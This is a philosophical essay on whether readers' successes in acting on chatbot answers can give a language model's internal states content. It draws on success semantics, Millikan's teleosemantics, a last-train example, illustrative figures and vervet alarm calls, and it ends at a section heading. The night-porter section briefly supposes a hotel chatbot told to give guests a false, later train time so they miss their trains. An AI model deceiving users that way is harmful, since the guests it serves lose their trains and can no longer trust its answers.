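# Users Acting on Model Answers as a Source of Content for Language Models

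## The question and the two theories behind it

A theory of content is a philosophical account of why a belief, a sentence or a signal is about one thing and not another. The content of a belief or sentence is what it represents, and its truth condition is the way the world must be for it to be true. The belief that it is raining, for example, is true if it is raining. A belief can be correct or incorrect only because it has content. Some theories derive content from action. On one of them, a belief's truth condition is whatever makes the actions based on it succeed. On another, a sign's content depends on what the user of the sign needs in order to do that user's job. These theories suit people and animals, which act. They are harder to apply to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because when a chatbot only answers questions, any action on the answers is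 taken by its readers.

Suppose a man wants to return a library book before he owes a fine. He asks a chatbot whether the town library opens on Mondays, and the screen shows the sentence "The library is open on Mondays". He believes it and walks there on Monday morning. He returns the book if the library is open and owes the fine if it is closed. The question is whether his success or failure can help give a truth condition to the sentence he read, or to anything inside the program that produced it.

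Content could attach to four things in this exchange: an internal state of the model, the printed sentence, the man's belief, and the walk he takes because of that belief. The internal state is some pattern among the numbers the program computes on the way to its answer, and it helps to cause the words on the screen. David Papineau, one of the philosophers behind the theories below, notes in his chapter *Teleosemantics* that sound waves or marks on paper convey a spoken or written message, while the vehicle of a belief is some arrangement of neurones. The walk is included because the oldest of these theories applied the word "belief" to actions themselves, although people call a walk successful or unsuccessful and seldom call it true.

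People don't distinguish the four in everyday complaints. Someone who says the chatbot was wrong about the library may mean only that its sentence about the opening hours was false. The further claim that something inside the model misrepresented those hours needs its own evidence.

Some newer systems do act. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes "agents" that connect a language model to external tools and databases. An agent that renewed the man's loan by itself would have its own successes and failures. The question here is about the simpler case, in which the model produces text and a person acts on it.

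### Ramsey's chicken and Whyte's formula

Success semantics goes back to a passage by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in Ramsey and Moore's symposium *Facts and Propositions* (1927). In his example, a chicken stops eating a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Somebody might say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Ramsey suggested that the behaviour is related to poison because it is useful if and only if the caterpillars really are poisonous. If they are harmless, the chicken misses a meal for nothing. He concluded more generally that any actions useful if and only if p might be called a "belief that p", and that such a belief is true if p.

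Ramsey then turned from the chicken to beliefs "expressed in words". He called the chicken's kind of belief important and said only that he preferred to discuss the other kind. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, takes him to have ruled out any extension of the idea to beliefs expressed in words, which is a stronger claim than Ramsey made. A few pages after that passage, Ramsey even asks why anyone should want to believe what is true, except that true beliefs more often have satisfactory effects. But he offered the definition only for the simple case, and everything a chatbot gives its readers is in words.

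J. T. Whyte dropped the limit. In 1990 he proposed a formula for beliefs of every kind, which Nanay quotes and *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* restates with letters for the belief and the desire. In slightly different words it runs:

> p is the truth condition of a belief B if, for any desire D, p would guarantee that the action B and D jointly cause fulfils D.

The phrase "any desire" matters most. If the man wants to return the book and believes that the library opens on Mondays, he goes to the library. If he wants to win a bet with his wife about the opening hours, the same belief leads him to bet on "open". The two actions have little in common except that both would succeed if the library were open on Monday, so that is what the belief is about. The word "guarantee" has drawn most of the criticism, since a person with a true belief can still fail for other reasons, as the traveller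 in the next section does.

In Whyte's formula, the belief and the desire belong to the same agent, and the theory depends on this more than its wording suggests. The theory also has to explain what gives desires their content. If a desire's content is whatever the agent's actions would bring about given true beliefs, the theory is circular, because it explains belief in terms of desire and desire in terms of belief. One way to avoid the circle is to identify the content as what both ends the desire and encourages the agent to act the same way next time. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* gives the example of a hungry person who drinks a pint of sour milk. The milk may well end the desire for food, but it does not encourage anyone to drink it again when hunger returns, so sour milk is not what the desire was for. The hunger, the relief and the changed habit all occur in the creature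 whose beliefs the theory sets out to explain, but in the library case none of these processes occurs in the chatbot.

### Functions, producers and consumers

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that derive content from functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most proponents understand functions historically. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound. Pumping is their function because the pumping of past hearts, not the thumping, explains why there are hearts today. A selected function is the past effect of a thing that explains why nature, or some other process, kept or copied things of its kind. A thing can have such a function and fail to perform it. A diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer secrete any.

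Functions can come from processes other than natural selection. Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book is a founding text of teleosemantics, allows for functions that arise when people copy one another's habits and tools. Papineau appeals to learning, and Fred Dretske to conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no settled view on which processes count, and the disagreement bears directly on machines that acquire their dispositions in training.

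Millikan's theory explains signs in terms of their users. The producer is the system that makes the sign, and the consumer is the system that uses the sign to do its own job. They may be parts of one animal or different animals, as when a beaver slaps the water with its tail and nearby beavers dive.

Millikan's frog example shows how the consumer's needs fix a truth condition. A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and a state of its visual system triggers the tongue. The visual system produces that state, and the digestive system is one of its consumers, since it can feed the frog only if the tongue brings something in. To find out what the state represents, Millikan asks what earlier digestive systems did that kept such systems in existence, and how the world had to match the visual state for them to do it. They fed frogs, which required food where the frog snapped,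 so the state's truth condition is that there is frog food there. She calls this the Normal condition, with a capital N, because it is the condition under which the consumer did its job in the past, however often or seldom it held. Oxygen and gravity were also present on those occasions, but she leaves them out because they do not explain why using the visual state helped the digestive system do its job.

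This account allows for error. If somebody flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the state occurs and the tongue shoots out, but no food arrives. The state is false because its truth condition comes from a long history of feeding, which one pellet does not change. A cruder theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, cannot count this as a mistake. The pellet caused the state, so it would be one of the things the state correctly represents.

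Papineau's version lies between Whyte's and Millikan's. Like Ramsey, he defines a belief's content by the success of the actions it leads to, and he uses a history of selection to define success. A desire's satisfaction condition is the effect for which some past selection favoured that desire, and a belief's truth condition is whatever must hold for the resulting action to satisfy the desire. In his example, a person who wants food goes to the fridge. The trip satisfies the desire only if there is food in the fridge, so that is what the person believes.

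Whyte's formula, unlike Millikan's theory, does not depend on the past, and this difference will matter repeatedly. The formula concerns what would happen if the agent acted, so it applies equally well to a belief that somebody formed a minute ago and will never act on. Millikan's theory concerns what did happen and why it led to more things of the same kind.

### From training to frozen weights

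A chat model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that record the strength of the connections between them. Millière and Buckner divide its making into two stages. In pretraining, the developers feed the network text, often trillions of words, and it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm adjusts the weights after each attempt to reduce the error. In post-training, the developers train the network further on example conversations and then on human preferences. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a common form of that last step. Reviewers choose the response they prefer from each pair, their choices train a second network to score responses, and those scores guide changes to the first network. The developers then usually put the model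 into service with its weights frozen, so each new question produces new activations but doesn't change the weights. The man with the library book uses the model at this stage. The reviewers who shaped it compared answers on a screen and were not asked to act on them by going to a library.

Teleosemantics can apply to a language model only if training is the right sort of selection. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein compare the pressure to reduce error with natural selection and hold that the finished weights can be seen as encoding the functions for which training selected them. On that view, a frozen model has selected functions, all of which it acquired before users read any of its answers.

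### Borrowed success

Whyte's formula does not cover the library case as it stands, because the model's state and the man's desire belong to different parties. A small alteration makes it fit. Let M be an internal state of the model that helps to cause an answer:

> p is the truth condition of M if p would guarantee that the actions M causes through the answer fulfil readers' desires.

This is the principle of borrowed success. In the library case, M causes the sentence, the sentence causes the man's belief, and the belief and his desire together cause the walk. The fact that the library is open on Mondays guarantees, as far as any one fact can, that the walk achieves its purpose, and the same holds for other readers who ask about the library for other purposes. So M is true if the library opens on Mondays. The principle also allows for error. If the town has cut the library's hours, M still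 occurs, but the man finds the doors locked, and M was false.

However, the principle is very easy to satisfy. The electrical signal in the man's router also causes his walk by way of the answer, and the same fact guarantees that the walk succeeds. Whyte's formula avoided this problem because it started from something already identified as a belief. The altered formula does not distinguish M from the other links in the causal chain. Its defender could restrict M to states that later computations in the model use, but then the reader's success would no longer be the only thing that determines content. Alternatively, the defender could accept that the router's signal also has content.

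That last reply is less strange than it sounds if the content is derived. A thing has derived content only because of the minds or practices of the people who use or designed it. The mark near the bottom of a fuel gauge means "nearly empty" in this way, and no one thinks the gauge has beliefs about the tank. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, recall that Steve Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" was how a machine's symbols could acquire meaning rather than inherit it from human interpreters. Any content that M has because of readers' desires is inherited in this sense. That content could still have a definite truth condition, but it would be a poor reason to credit the model with a belief about the library.

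The parallel principle for Millikan's theory treats readers as the consumers of M:

> A model's state M has the truth condition p if two conditions are met. First, training or copying preserved states of M's kind because readers succeeded when they used answers those states helped produce. Second, p had to hold for those readers to succeed.

The router's signal is no longer an obvious problem, since nobody selected that pattern of voltages for what it did for library users. But the man's walk no longer counts as a source of content either. Whatever happens to him happens after the weights have stopped changing, so it cannot explain why they are as they are. Such outcomes could help explain a model's weights only if somebody collected them and trained a later model on them.

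Depending on which of these principles one accepts, and on what one thinks of printed sentences, readers' successes could supply truth conditions at any of these points:

- The reader's belief only. The man's success bears on what he believed, and the model was one of the causes of his believing it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a reason to stop here, since they hold that literal meaning requires intentions of a kind that the models cannot plausibly have.
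- The printed sentence as well, but nothing inside the model. The sentence would then resemble the mark on the fuel gauge.
- The internal state as well, in every case where readers act on the answers. This is borrowed success as stated above.
- The internal state as well, but only where a feedback loop carries readers' outcomes back into the weights. This is the Millikan version.

A sentence can have a truth condition that doesn't depend on anyone's success in acting on it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the view that language models' outputs have meaning and truth-value, and its subtitle mentions design intention and derivative reference. Millière and Buckner report another view, due to Lederman and Mahowald, that the outputs inherit their meaning from the human writing in the training data. If either account is right, "The library is open on Mondays" was true or false before the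 man left his house, and he only found out which by walking there. To show that readers' successes give the sentence its content, one would need a case in which the ordinary meaning of the words leaves part of the content undetermined and the successes determine it.

Nobody seems to have defended borrowed success in full in print. The nearest published views place the decisive success, or the decisive consumer, somewhere other than with the user. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) looks for the consumers of a representation among the later components of the same network. Williams places the decisive success in training. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, that the news travels slowly, and that nobody retrains the model. The model's answer "Warsaw" then fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write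 next, because most people still write "Warsaw". He proposes to decide between the two tasks by asking which outcomes stabilised the model's dispositions in training. If a lobbyist takes the train to Warsaw to find a ministry that has moved, her failure is irrelevant on his proposal, whereas borrowed success would count it against the model's state whatever the training had rewarded.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can favour internal states that track the world whenever standards from outside language, such as factual accuracy, influence what the training rewards. Critics doubt that training connects models to the world in this way. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that the models' selection history is connected to the world through human raters and does not count as the models' own. *Do LLMs Really Represent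 the World?* argues that pretraining produces states that represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these states towards what people believe. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, holds that a model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions that its makers have constructed.

The critics have a point about raters, as the library case shows. If every reviewer had wrongly believed that the library was open on Mondays, they would have preferred the false answer, and training would have strengthened whatever states produced it. Training rewarded agreement with the reviewers, which favors true answers only to the extent that the reviewers are right. The man at the locked door, however, fails to get in no matter what anyone believes.

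## A traveller and the last train

A woman is having dinner with friends in a city an hour by train from her home. She wants to stay as long as she can and still sleep at home that night. She asks a chatbot when the last train leaves and gets the reply "The last train leaves at 23:40". The model's weights are frozen and it has no access to a live timetable, so the reply depends on what training stored in the weights. She believes the answer, leaves the restaurant at 23:15 and reaches the station at 23:30.

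Applying borrowed success to her case starts with M, a pattern of activation that helps to cause "23:40" in the answer. If M had been different, the screen would have shown another time. The answer causes her belief, which, together with her desires, causes her to leave at 23:15. The next step is to find the fact that would guarantee that leaving then gives her what she wants.

To get home, she needs only a train to her town at 23:40 or a little later, whether or not another follows. The word "last" matters for her other desire, because if there were a train at 00:10, she could have stayed for dessert. The fact that would satisfy both desires is that the last train leaves at 23:40. If the same holds for other readers with other plans, that fact is M's truth condition, and M is false if the railway has moved the last train to 23:10.

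### The traveller's other beliefs

Her plan also depended on her beliefs that the walk took fifteen minutes and that the train left from platform 4. If it left from platform 9, over a footbridge, she might miss it even though she had the time right. Simon Blackburn, whom Nanay quotes, objects to success semantics on these grounds. He writes that no fact guarantees success, because there may be "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that could misdirect what she does. Beliefs produce actions in groups, which philosophers call the holism of the mental, so a missed train shows at most that something in the group was false.

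The standard reply compares several actions that share a belief, much as one solves simultaneous equations. The traveller might act on the chatbot's answer in three ways:

- Leaving at 23:15 succeeds if the last train leaves at 23:40, the walk takes fifteen minutes and the train goes from platform 4.
- Asking her sister to meet her at 00:40 succeeds if the last train leaves at 23:40, the journey takes an hour and the sister stays awake.
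- Betting a friend that the last train leaves at 23:40 succeeds if it does and the friend pays his debts.

The departure time is the only condition listed for all three actions, so it is the truth condition of the belief behind them. Her belief about the platform contributes to other actions, and comparing the conditions for those actions identifies its truth condition in the same way.

The reply also works for M, but the side beliefs then belong to the readers. Working out M's truth condition requires also working out what the readers believe about platforms and sisters. Both can be worked out together, so this isn't circular. But M's content then depends on minds outside the model, which someone who regards that content as derived can accept.

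A false belief can also lead to success. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) imagines someone who believes that the four o'clock train to London leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. Suppose the traveller's train really leaves at 23:30 and her watch is ten minutes fast. She reaches the platform at 23:25, when her watch shows 23:35, and catches the train. Whyte answers, and Dokic and Engel agree, that all the actions a belief could lead to will succeed only if the belief is true. The fast watch would not win her the bet, and a reader with an accurate watch who acted on the same answer would miss the train.

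Readers who only half believe an answer are a harder case for borrowed success. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* describes Ida, who believes something to degree 0.5 and takes a bet that pays her $500 if it is false and costs her nothing otherwise. Her action fulfils her desire for money if the thing she half believes is false. A traveller who half trusts the chatbot is more likely to go to the station at 22:30 to be safe. She then gets home if the last train leaves at any time after about 22:45, so her success does not single out 23:40. Many people know that chatbots make mistakes, so such hedging is probably common. A defender of borrowed success could count only the readers who act as if they fully believed the answer, but he would then need to know what readers believe before he could say what M represents.

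### A true belief and a missed train

Suppose that everything the traveller believes is true. She arrives at 23:30 for the last train, which leaves at 23:40, but she misses it because the ticket gates have jammed and the attendant has gone home. She had no belief about the gates. Robert Brandom objects to Whyte that an action can fail in this way even if every belief behind it is true. Nanay illustrates the objection with someone who knows that there are cookies in the kitchen cupboard but doesn't know that the cupboard is locked.

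The objection also applies to M. A departure at 23:40 did not guarantee that the traveller got home. The ticket gates also had to work, the track had to be clear, and the driver had to turn up. If M's truth condition is whatever guarantees success, it includes all of these, but nobody would take an answer about a departure time to be partly about ticket gates.

Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing physical will prevent them from succeeding, which he called a "no-impediment" belief. The traveller's no-impediment belief was false, so her failure no longer shows that an action based only on true beliefs can fail. Whyte's reply also implies that M is not to blame, since the false belief was hers and the chatbot's answer was not about gates.

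Nanay argues that Whyte can define the no-impediment belief in two ways and that neither saves the theory. One is as a belief that people need before they will act. The traveller would have stayed at the table if she had believed that the gates were jammed, but to set out she only had to lack that belief, which is different from believing that the gates were working. People also act when they think they merely have a chance, as she would if she ran for the train at 23:38. She could be right that she had a chance and still miss it.

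Alternatively, Whyte might define the no-impediment belief as whatever belief, when added to the others, makes success certain. The traveller's would be something like "if the last train leaves at 23:40, the walk takes fifteen minutes and the train goes from platform 4, I will catch it". If this and her other beliefs are all true, she catches the train, but only because the definition of the extra belief guarantees it. The guarantee would hold equally well with 23:10 in place of 23:40 throughout. Nanay concludes that the theory becomes vacuous, and Brandom had made a similar charge.

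González de Prado Salas thinks this charge is too quick. Each guarantee may be trivial, but we can still learn something by comparing actions based on the same belief. Jammed gates spoil the traveller's walk but do not affect her bet, and this difference shows that her belief about the train was not partly about the gates.

His own objection concerns obstacles that the actions share. In his example, someone believes that the water in a pot is boiling. She may cook fresh pasta in it or use it to set a thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta spoils only the cooking and a lot of salt spoils only the calibration, so comparing the two actions eliminates both obstacles. But very low air pressure spoils both actions, and so does someone knocking over the pot. A third action might eliminate the air pressure, but nothing guarantees that the list of shared obstacles will ever end. Imagining actions that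 she is not disposed to perform doesn't help either, because the content of her belief then depends on which ones we add.

Dokic and Engel tried to supply the missing beliefs without assuming that people think about the gates. On their account, a person implicitly believes something if she has not considered it but her experience would immediately justify her in believing it. A traveller who walks through the gates and boards the train therefore implicitly believes that the gates are working. As González de Prado Salas points out, this works only when the action succeeds. A traveller stuck outside has no experience that would justify believing that the gates are working, so the account still gives her no false belief to explain her failure.

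Blackburn gives up the guarantee. In his version, which González de Prado Salas quotes, part of a representation refers to a thing if, when actions based on it succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. The traveller at the jammed gates is no problem for this version, because she had no success to explain. On a night when she does get home, it is partly because of when the last train leaves, but also because the gates work. González de Prado Salas doubts that there is a principled way to decide which facts an explanation should include. People decide according to their interests, so her sister would mention the departure time and a signalling engineer would mention the signals.

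### Ten thousand readers

One person acts on a belief in a limited number of ways. González de Prado Salas notes that young children and animals probably perform too few kinds of action for the comparisons to work, and that the same may be true of adults. A chatbot can have thousands of readers with different plans and different mistaken beliefs. If success semantics needs a wide range of actions, it may work better for M than for the traveller's own belief.

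Suppose that the frozen model gives the answer 23:40 all year, while the last train leaves at 23:40 in summer and at 23:10 in winter. Ten thousand people ask about it in each season and all of them believe the answer. The change of timetable is essential. Figures from the summer alone would show how many readers succeeded, but they could not show that success depended on the departure time, which never varied. These figures are invented:

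| What the readers want | Readers in each season | Successes in summer | Successes in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| To travel home | 6,000 | 5,400 | 300 |
| To win a bet that the last train leaves at 23:40 | 3,000 | 2,900 | 0 |
| To record music beside the line after the last train | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| All readers | 10,000 | 9,200 | 1,200 |

The 300 winter travellers got home because their train was half an hour late. The musicians start at 23:45 and do equally well in both seasons, since no train passes after that time.

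The success rate is 92 per cent in summer and 12 per cent in winter. The 800 failures in summer have many causes, such as wrong platforms, jammed gates and friends who refuse to pay. If these troubles are about as common in winter, they can't explain the gap of 80 percentage points, but the timetable can. Pooling therefore deals with Blackburn's rubbish in the head quite well, as long as different readers have different rubbish.

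Including the bettors makes the result look easier to reach than it is. A bet pays out according to what its words already mean, so it is poor evidence that success gives the words their meaning. Without the bettors, the travellers show that there must be a train at 23:40 or later. Testing whether the answer also excludes later trains would require a week in which the railway kept the 23:40 and added a train at 00:30. The travellers would still get home, but the musicians would hear a train on their recordings. Together, the two groups would establish that the answer requires a train at 23:40 and none after it.

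However, people who use the same chatbot may also share its mistakes. Suppose that 3,000 of the summer travellers also ask how far the station is, and the model answers that it is a ten-minute walk when it is really twenty-five. They all set out too late, including about 2,700 who would otherwise have caught the train, so successes fall from 9,200 to 6,500 even though the answer about the train was true. An analyst could find the cause by comparing the travellers who asked about the walk with those who did not. If every traveller had asked, she would have to rely on the other groups.

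Some conditions are the same in every case the figures cover. If the authorities had evacuated the city, the travellers, the musicians and most of the bettors would have failed together. They didn't, so the figures fit "the last train leaves at 23:40" and "the last train leaves at 23:40 and nobody evacuates the city" equally well. A bettor in another country might eliminate that condition, but González de Prado Salas's argument would then apply to another condition. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the answers are useful, but it matters for a theory on which success determines the truth condition, because the figures leave the truth condition undetermined.

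Everyone in the table read the chatbot's answer and believed it, so M, the printed sentence and the readers' beliefs always occurred together. We can infer a truth condition from the figures, but not which of the three has it. To find out, we would need people who hold the same belief but got it from somewhere else.

### A chatbot or a timetable

Suppose that one of the traveller's friends has a photograph of the station timetable on his phone, and that she reads 23:40 there instead. She leaves at the same time and takes the same route. Let S be the event that she gets home, B that she believes that the last train leaves at 23:40, and T that it does. With the success rates of the travellers in the table, the probabilities are:

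> P(S | B, T, chatbot) = P(S | B, T, timetable) = 0.90
>
> P(S | B, not T, chatbot) = P(S | B, not T, timetable) = 0.05

The vertical line means "given that". Once we know what she believes and when the train leaves, the source of her belief makes no difference to her chances. Statisticians say that the belief and the departure time together "screen off" the source.

The source still affects how often the belief is true. If the chatbot is right about last trains 70 per cent of the time and the timetable 99 per cent, people who believe what they read get home at these rates:

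> chatbot: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.645
>
> timetable: 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.8915

She would do better to trust the timetable, but only because her belief would then be true more often. What the belief represents accounts for none of the difference.

This is the main argument that readers' successes give content only to readers' beliefs. The traveller's desire, her belief and the train are enough to explain why she got home. M explains how she came to have the belief, as the ink on the timetable would have. If her success is the same with or without M, it is hard to see how that success could give M a truth condition.

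But the same reasoning would deprive her own belief of content. Her brain moves her legs by sending commands to the muscles, and these commands stand closer to the walk than the belief does. Let G be the whole series of commands that she sends that evening. Then:

> P(S | G, T, B) = P(S | G, T)

Once the commands to the traveller's legs and the train are fixed, the belief makes no further difference. If a neuroscientist sent the same commands to the legs of someone who had never heard of the 23:40, that person would end up in the same carriage. The commands screen off the belief, as happens whenever one cause works entirely through another. Screening off therefore shows the order of the causes, but not which of them has content. Anyone who uses it against M must explain why it doesn't count against beliefs too.

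The natural explanation is that the belief and the muscle commands belong to one agent, while M belongs to something else. Whyte's formula does pair a belief with a desire of the same agent. But the boundary between the agent and everything else needs a justification other than the traveller's skin. If she wrote 23:40 on the back of her hand and then forgot the time, the ink would go with her to the station and guide her there, but it would not be a belief.

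A better justification is what beliefs do inside an agent. The traveller's belief combines with her wish to stay late and keeps her at the table. If she hears that the footbridge is closed, the same belief makes her leave early. If she finds the station dark at 23:30, she gives up the belief. A command to the muscles of her left foot is closer to the action but has no such range of effects, which is a good reason to credit the belief with content and not the command.

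M has some of these features. If a traveller says she is fifteen minutes from the station and asks when to leave, M may combine with other states of the model to produce the answer 23:25. But the desire the journey fulfils is the traveller's, and if she misses the train, M will occur again when the next person asks. The boundary of the agent therefore does distinguish her belief from M, because her belief works together with her desires and responds to her failures. This reason doesn't depend on the probabilities, since it would hold whether or not the belief screened off its source.

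### Nanay's narrower theory

Nanay's own theory is close to the conclusion that the argument about muscle commands seemed to require. The traveller got her belief from a sentence and could repeat it to her sister, so it is the kind of belief that Ramsey left out of his definition. Nanay restricts his theory in a similar way. On his theory, success fixes the content only of the states that lead directly to an action, which he calls pragmatic representations. They represent the properties that the action depends on, such as an apple's location, size and weight.

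Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs. Some science museums let people try to throw a basketball into a basket while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first and succeed after several attempts. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they relearn the throw. He says that what they believe and see stays the same while they relearn it. Something that guides the throw changes, so it can't be one of their beliefs.

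Nanay also replaces the guarantee with a probability. If a pragmatic representation is correct, the action it guides is more likely to succeed, whatever else is going on in the person's mind. When the traveller reaches for the handle of the carriage door, she is more likely to grasp it if she represents its position and size correctly, whatever she believes about timetables. A true belief about the 23:40, however, makes her more likely to get home only if her other beliefs are in order, and it does not help if she has confused two stations.

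Correctly representing the handle also makes smaller actions, such as reaching towards it, more likely to succeed. Nanay therefore ties the content to the largest action that the representation on its own makes more likely to succeed. In her case that is grasping the handle, not opening the door, because she may pull at a door that slides.

These representations contain very little. Nanay considers a woman who wants to slap Archibald Leach, the man film audiences knew as Cary Grant. The state that guides her hand represents where his face is, and it would be the same if she wanted to slap Cary Grant. Likewise, the state that guides the traveller's hand represents a handle at a certain distance, but not which train the handle belongs to.

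On this theory, success gives content neither to M nor to the traveller's belief about the last train. Nanay says that the content of beliefs needs some other explanation, which he does not try to give. His theory therefore does not support the view that M lacks content while readers' beliefs get theirs from success. It may also face the problem of the jammed gates, since González de Prado Salas argues that unforeseen obstacles undermine Nanay's version too.

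### Asking the night porter

Suppose the traveller had instead asked the night porter at a hotel next to the restaurant, and he had told her that the last train leaves at 23:40. Her own belief would screen off his, just as it screened off M. Her chances of getting home would depend on what she believes and on the train, and his belief would make no further difference. Yet nobody would conclude from this that the porter's belief has no content.

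Success semantics can explain why without appealing to the traveller. The porter takes the same train when his shift ends early. His journey succeeds if the last train leaves at 23:40, so his belief has that truth condition whether or not he tells anyone. The explanation still holds if he drives to work, because Whyte's formula concerns what he would do, and he would go to the station for the 23:40 if his car broke down.

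One could try the same move for M by imagining that a developer connects the model to a booking system, so that M helps to cause the purchase of a ticket for the 23:40. But someone has to add the booking system and an aim for it to serve, whereas the porter already wants to get home and can walk to the station. A developer might instead use M in a program that predicts which times people will type into a search box. M would then contribute to success if people type "23:40", regardless of when the train leaves. González de Prado Salas's warning about imagined actions applies here, since M's truth condition would depend on which system we imagined connecting the model to.

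A dishonest porter raises a difficulty for borrowed success itself. Suppose he knows that the last train leaves at 23:10 but tells the traveller 23:40 so that she will miss it and take a room. His belief that it leaves at 23:10 is one of the causes of his answer, and her success would be guaranteed if the last train left at 23:40. Borrowed success therefore gives his belief the truth condition that the last train leaves at 23:40, and so makes it false. But his belief is true, which is why his answer is a lie.

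A defender could count all the porter's guests, which would give the right result if he mostly answered honestly, but not if he lied to every guest. Even then, his belief would have its ordinary truth condition, because he would leave in time for the 23:10 if he were going home himself. Now suppose the hotel replaces him with a chatbot and instructs it to give guests a departure time half an hour too late. The model might have an internal state that occurs because the training text gave 23:10, and that leads every guest to read 23:40. The guests' missed trains would show that the printed answer was false. Judged by borrowed success, the state behind it would be false too, and the model makes no journeys of its own that could show otherwise.

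## Alarm calls and a two-signal game

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler reported in 1980 that monkeys run into the trees when they hear a leopard call, look up at an eagle call and look down at a snake call. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau argues that these responses determine what the calls represent. If he is right, one animal's action can fix the content of another animal's call, much as a reader's action would have to fix the content of a chatbot's answer.

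The caller produces the sign and the hearers consume it. On Papineau's analysis, a call is true in the circumstance in which the hearers' response would help them survive. Looking up helps if an eagle is overhead, so an eagle call is true if there is one. The cause of a call doesn't affect what would make it true. Papineau imagines, without claiming that real vervets are like this, that clouds and aeroplanes set off most eagle calls. Those calls are false, because looking up at a cloud or an aeroplane doesn't help a monkey survive. Selection can still preserve the call, since an unnecessary glance does little harm compared with missing an eagle, which can be fatal. If readers' needs fixed the content of a chatbot's answers in the same way, its answers could be about last trains even if most of them were wrong.

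This account requires only that the hearers look up, not that they think about eagles. Papineau regards this as an advantage, because a theory that explained the call by the hearers' thoughts would also have to explain what gives those thoughts their content. The traveller, unlike a vervet, had to form a belief from what she read before she could act on it.

### The state behind the call

Papineau also attributes content to the monkeys' brain states. He supposes that a vervet has three such states, one for each predator, which its visual system produces and its motor control system consumes. A monkey that sees an eagle when it is alone still has a state that represents an eagle, because the function of that state is to make the monkey itself respond appropriately to an eagle. The state's content is therefore determined by the caller's own escape rather than by the hearers' responses, which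 determine the content of the call. The night porter's belief about the train was independent of his guests for much the same reason.

Unlike a chatbot, real vervets also escape from the danger themselves, so we need an imaginary case to show whether hearers alone could give content to a caller's internal state. Suppose that some vervets keep watch from a crevice that no eagle can enter, and have a brain state E that only sets off the eagle call. Suppose also that selection preserved E because the watchers' young survived when they heard the call. The part of the brain that makes the call is E's consumer. Its job is to get other monkeys to look up when there is an eagle, and it can do that only if an eagle is there when E occurs. E therefore represents an eagle, although no monkey with E has ever had to escape from one.

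The theory already allows for chains like this. In Papineau's example, one part of the visual system detects edges, and its consumer is another part that represents whole objects. The honeybee's dance may work through a similar chain. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the form of the dance varies with the distance and direction of the nectar. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* illustrates this with a simplified code, in which a fast waggle straight up the comb sends the other bees 800 metres towards the sun. The dance is true if there is nectar where they then fly. Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) mentions evidence that the dance first leads a bee to mark the nectar's location on an inner map, and that the bee then flies there. The dance still represents the nectar, because the mark is there to guide the flight.

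So teleosemantics allows internal states to have content, as well as outward signs. M, the state of the model that helps to cause an answer, could represent a departure time because readers need to catch trains. But selection preserved E because it helped hearers survive, and a frozen model's states have not been selected for their effects on the people who now read its answers.

### Why the two sides must cooperate

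Jacob explains in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency* that, for Millikan, the producer and the consumer must have evolved together so that each can do its job in the normal way only if the other does too. Calling would be pointless if nobody looked up, as would looking up if the calls had nothing to do with eagles. Language works similarly on her view, except that speakers and hearers adapt to each other mostly through learning. Speakers repeat the words that have had the effects they want, and hearers keep responding as they do because they benefit often enough.

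Without a cooperation requirement, the theory would attribute content to anything an animal makes use of. Laidre and Johnstone, in *Animal signals*, give the example of a mouse that rustles in the undergrowth as it looks for food. A predator can find the mouse by the sound, and its pounce succeeds only if a mouse is there. If the predator's success were enough for content, the rustle would represent a mouse, and the same noise made by the wind would be a false report of one. But mice rustle because they are foraging, not because the sound helps predators catch them, and they would do better if they could forage silently.

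Biologists call the rustle a cue. A cue carries information that others can use, but it did not evolve to convey it. Laidre and Johnstone define a signal as an act or structure that evolved to convey information, changes what its recipients do, and on average benefits both sides. A vervet's alarm call is a signal in this sense. This definition also helps explain error. If an animal mistakes the wind for a mouse, only the animal is wrong. But a false alarm call is itself defective, because the caller's job was to help the hearers by calling when there was a predator.

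Cooperation doesn't require every signal to be honest. Some stomatopods, a group of crustaceans, threaten rivals even while moulting, when they couldn't carry out the threat. The rivals retreat anyway, because few individuals are moulting at any one time and challenging one that can fight is very dangerous. But Laidre and Johnstone also report that vervets stop responding to individuals whose alarms have proved unreliable. If hotel guests could compare their experiences, they would therefore soon stop relying on the chatbot that gives every guest a false departure time.

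### Doubts about human hearers

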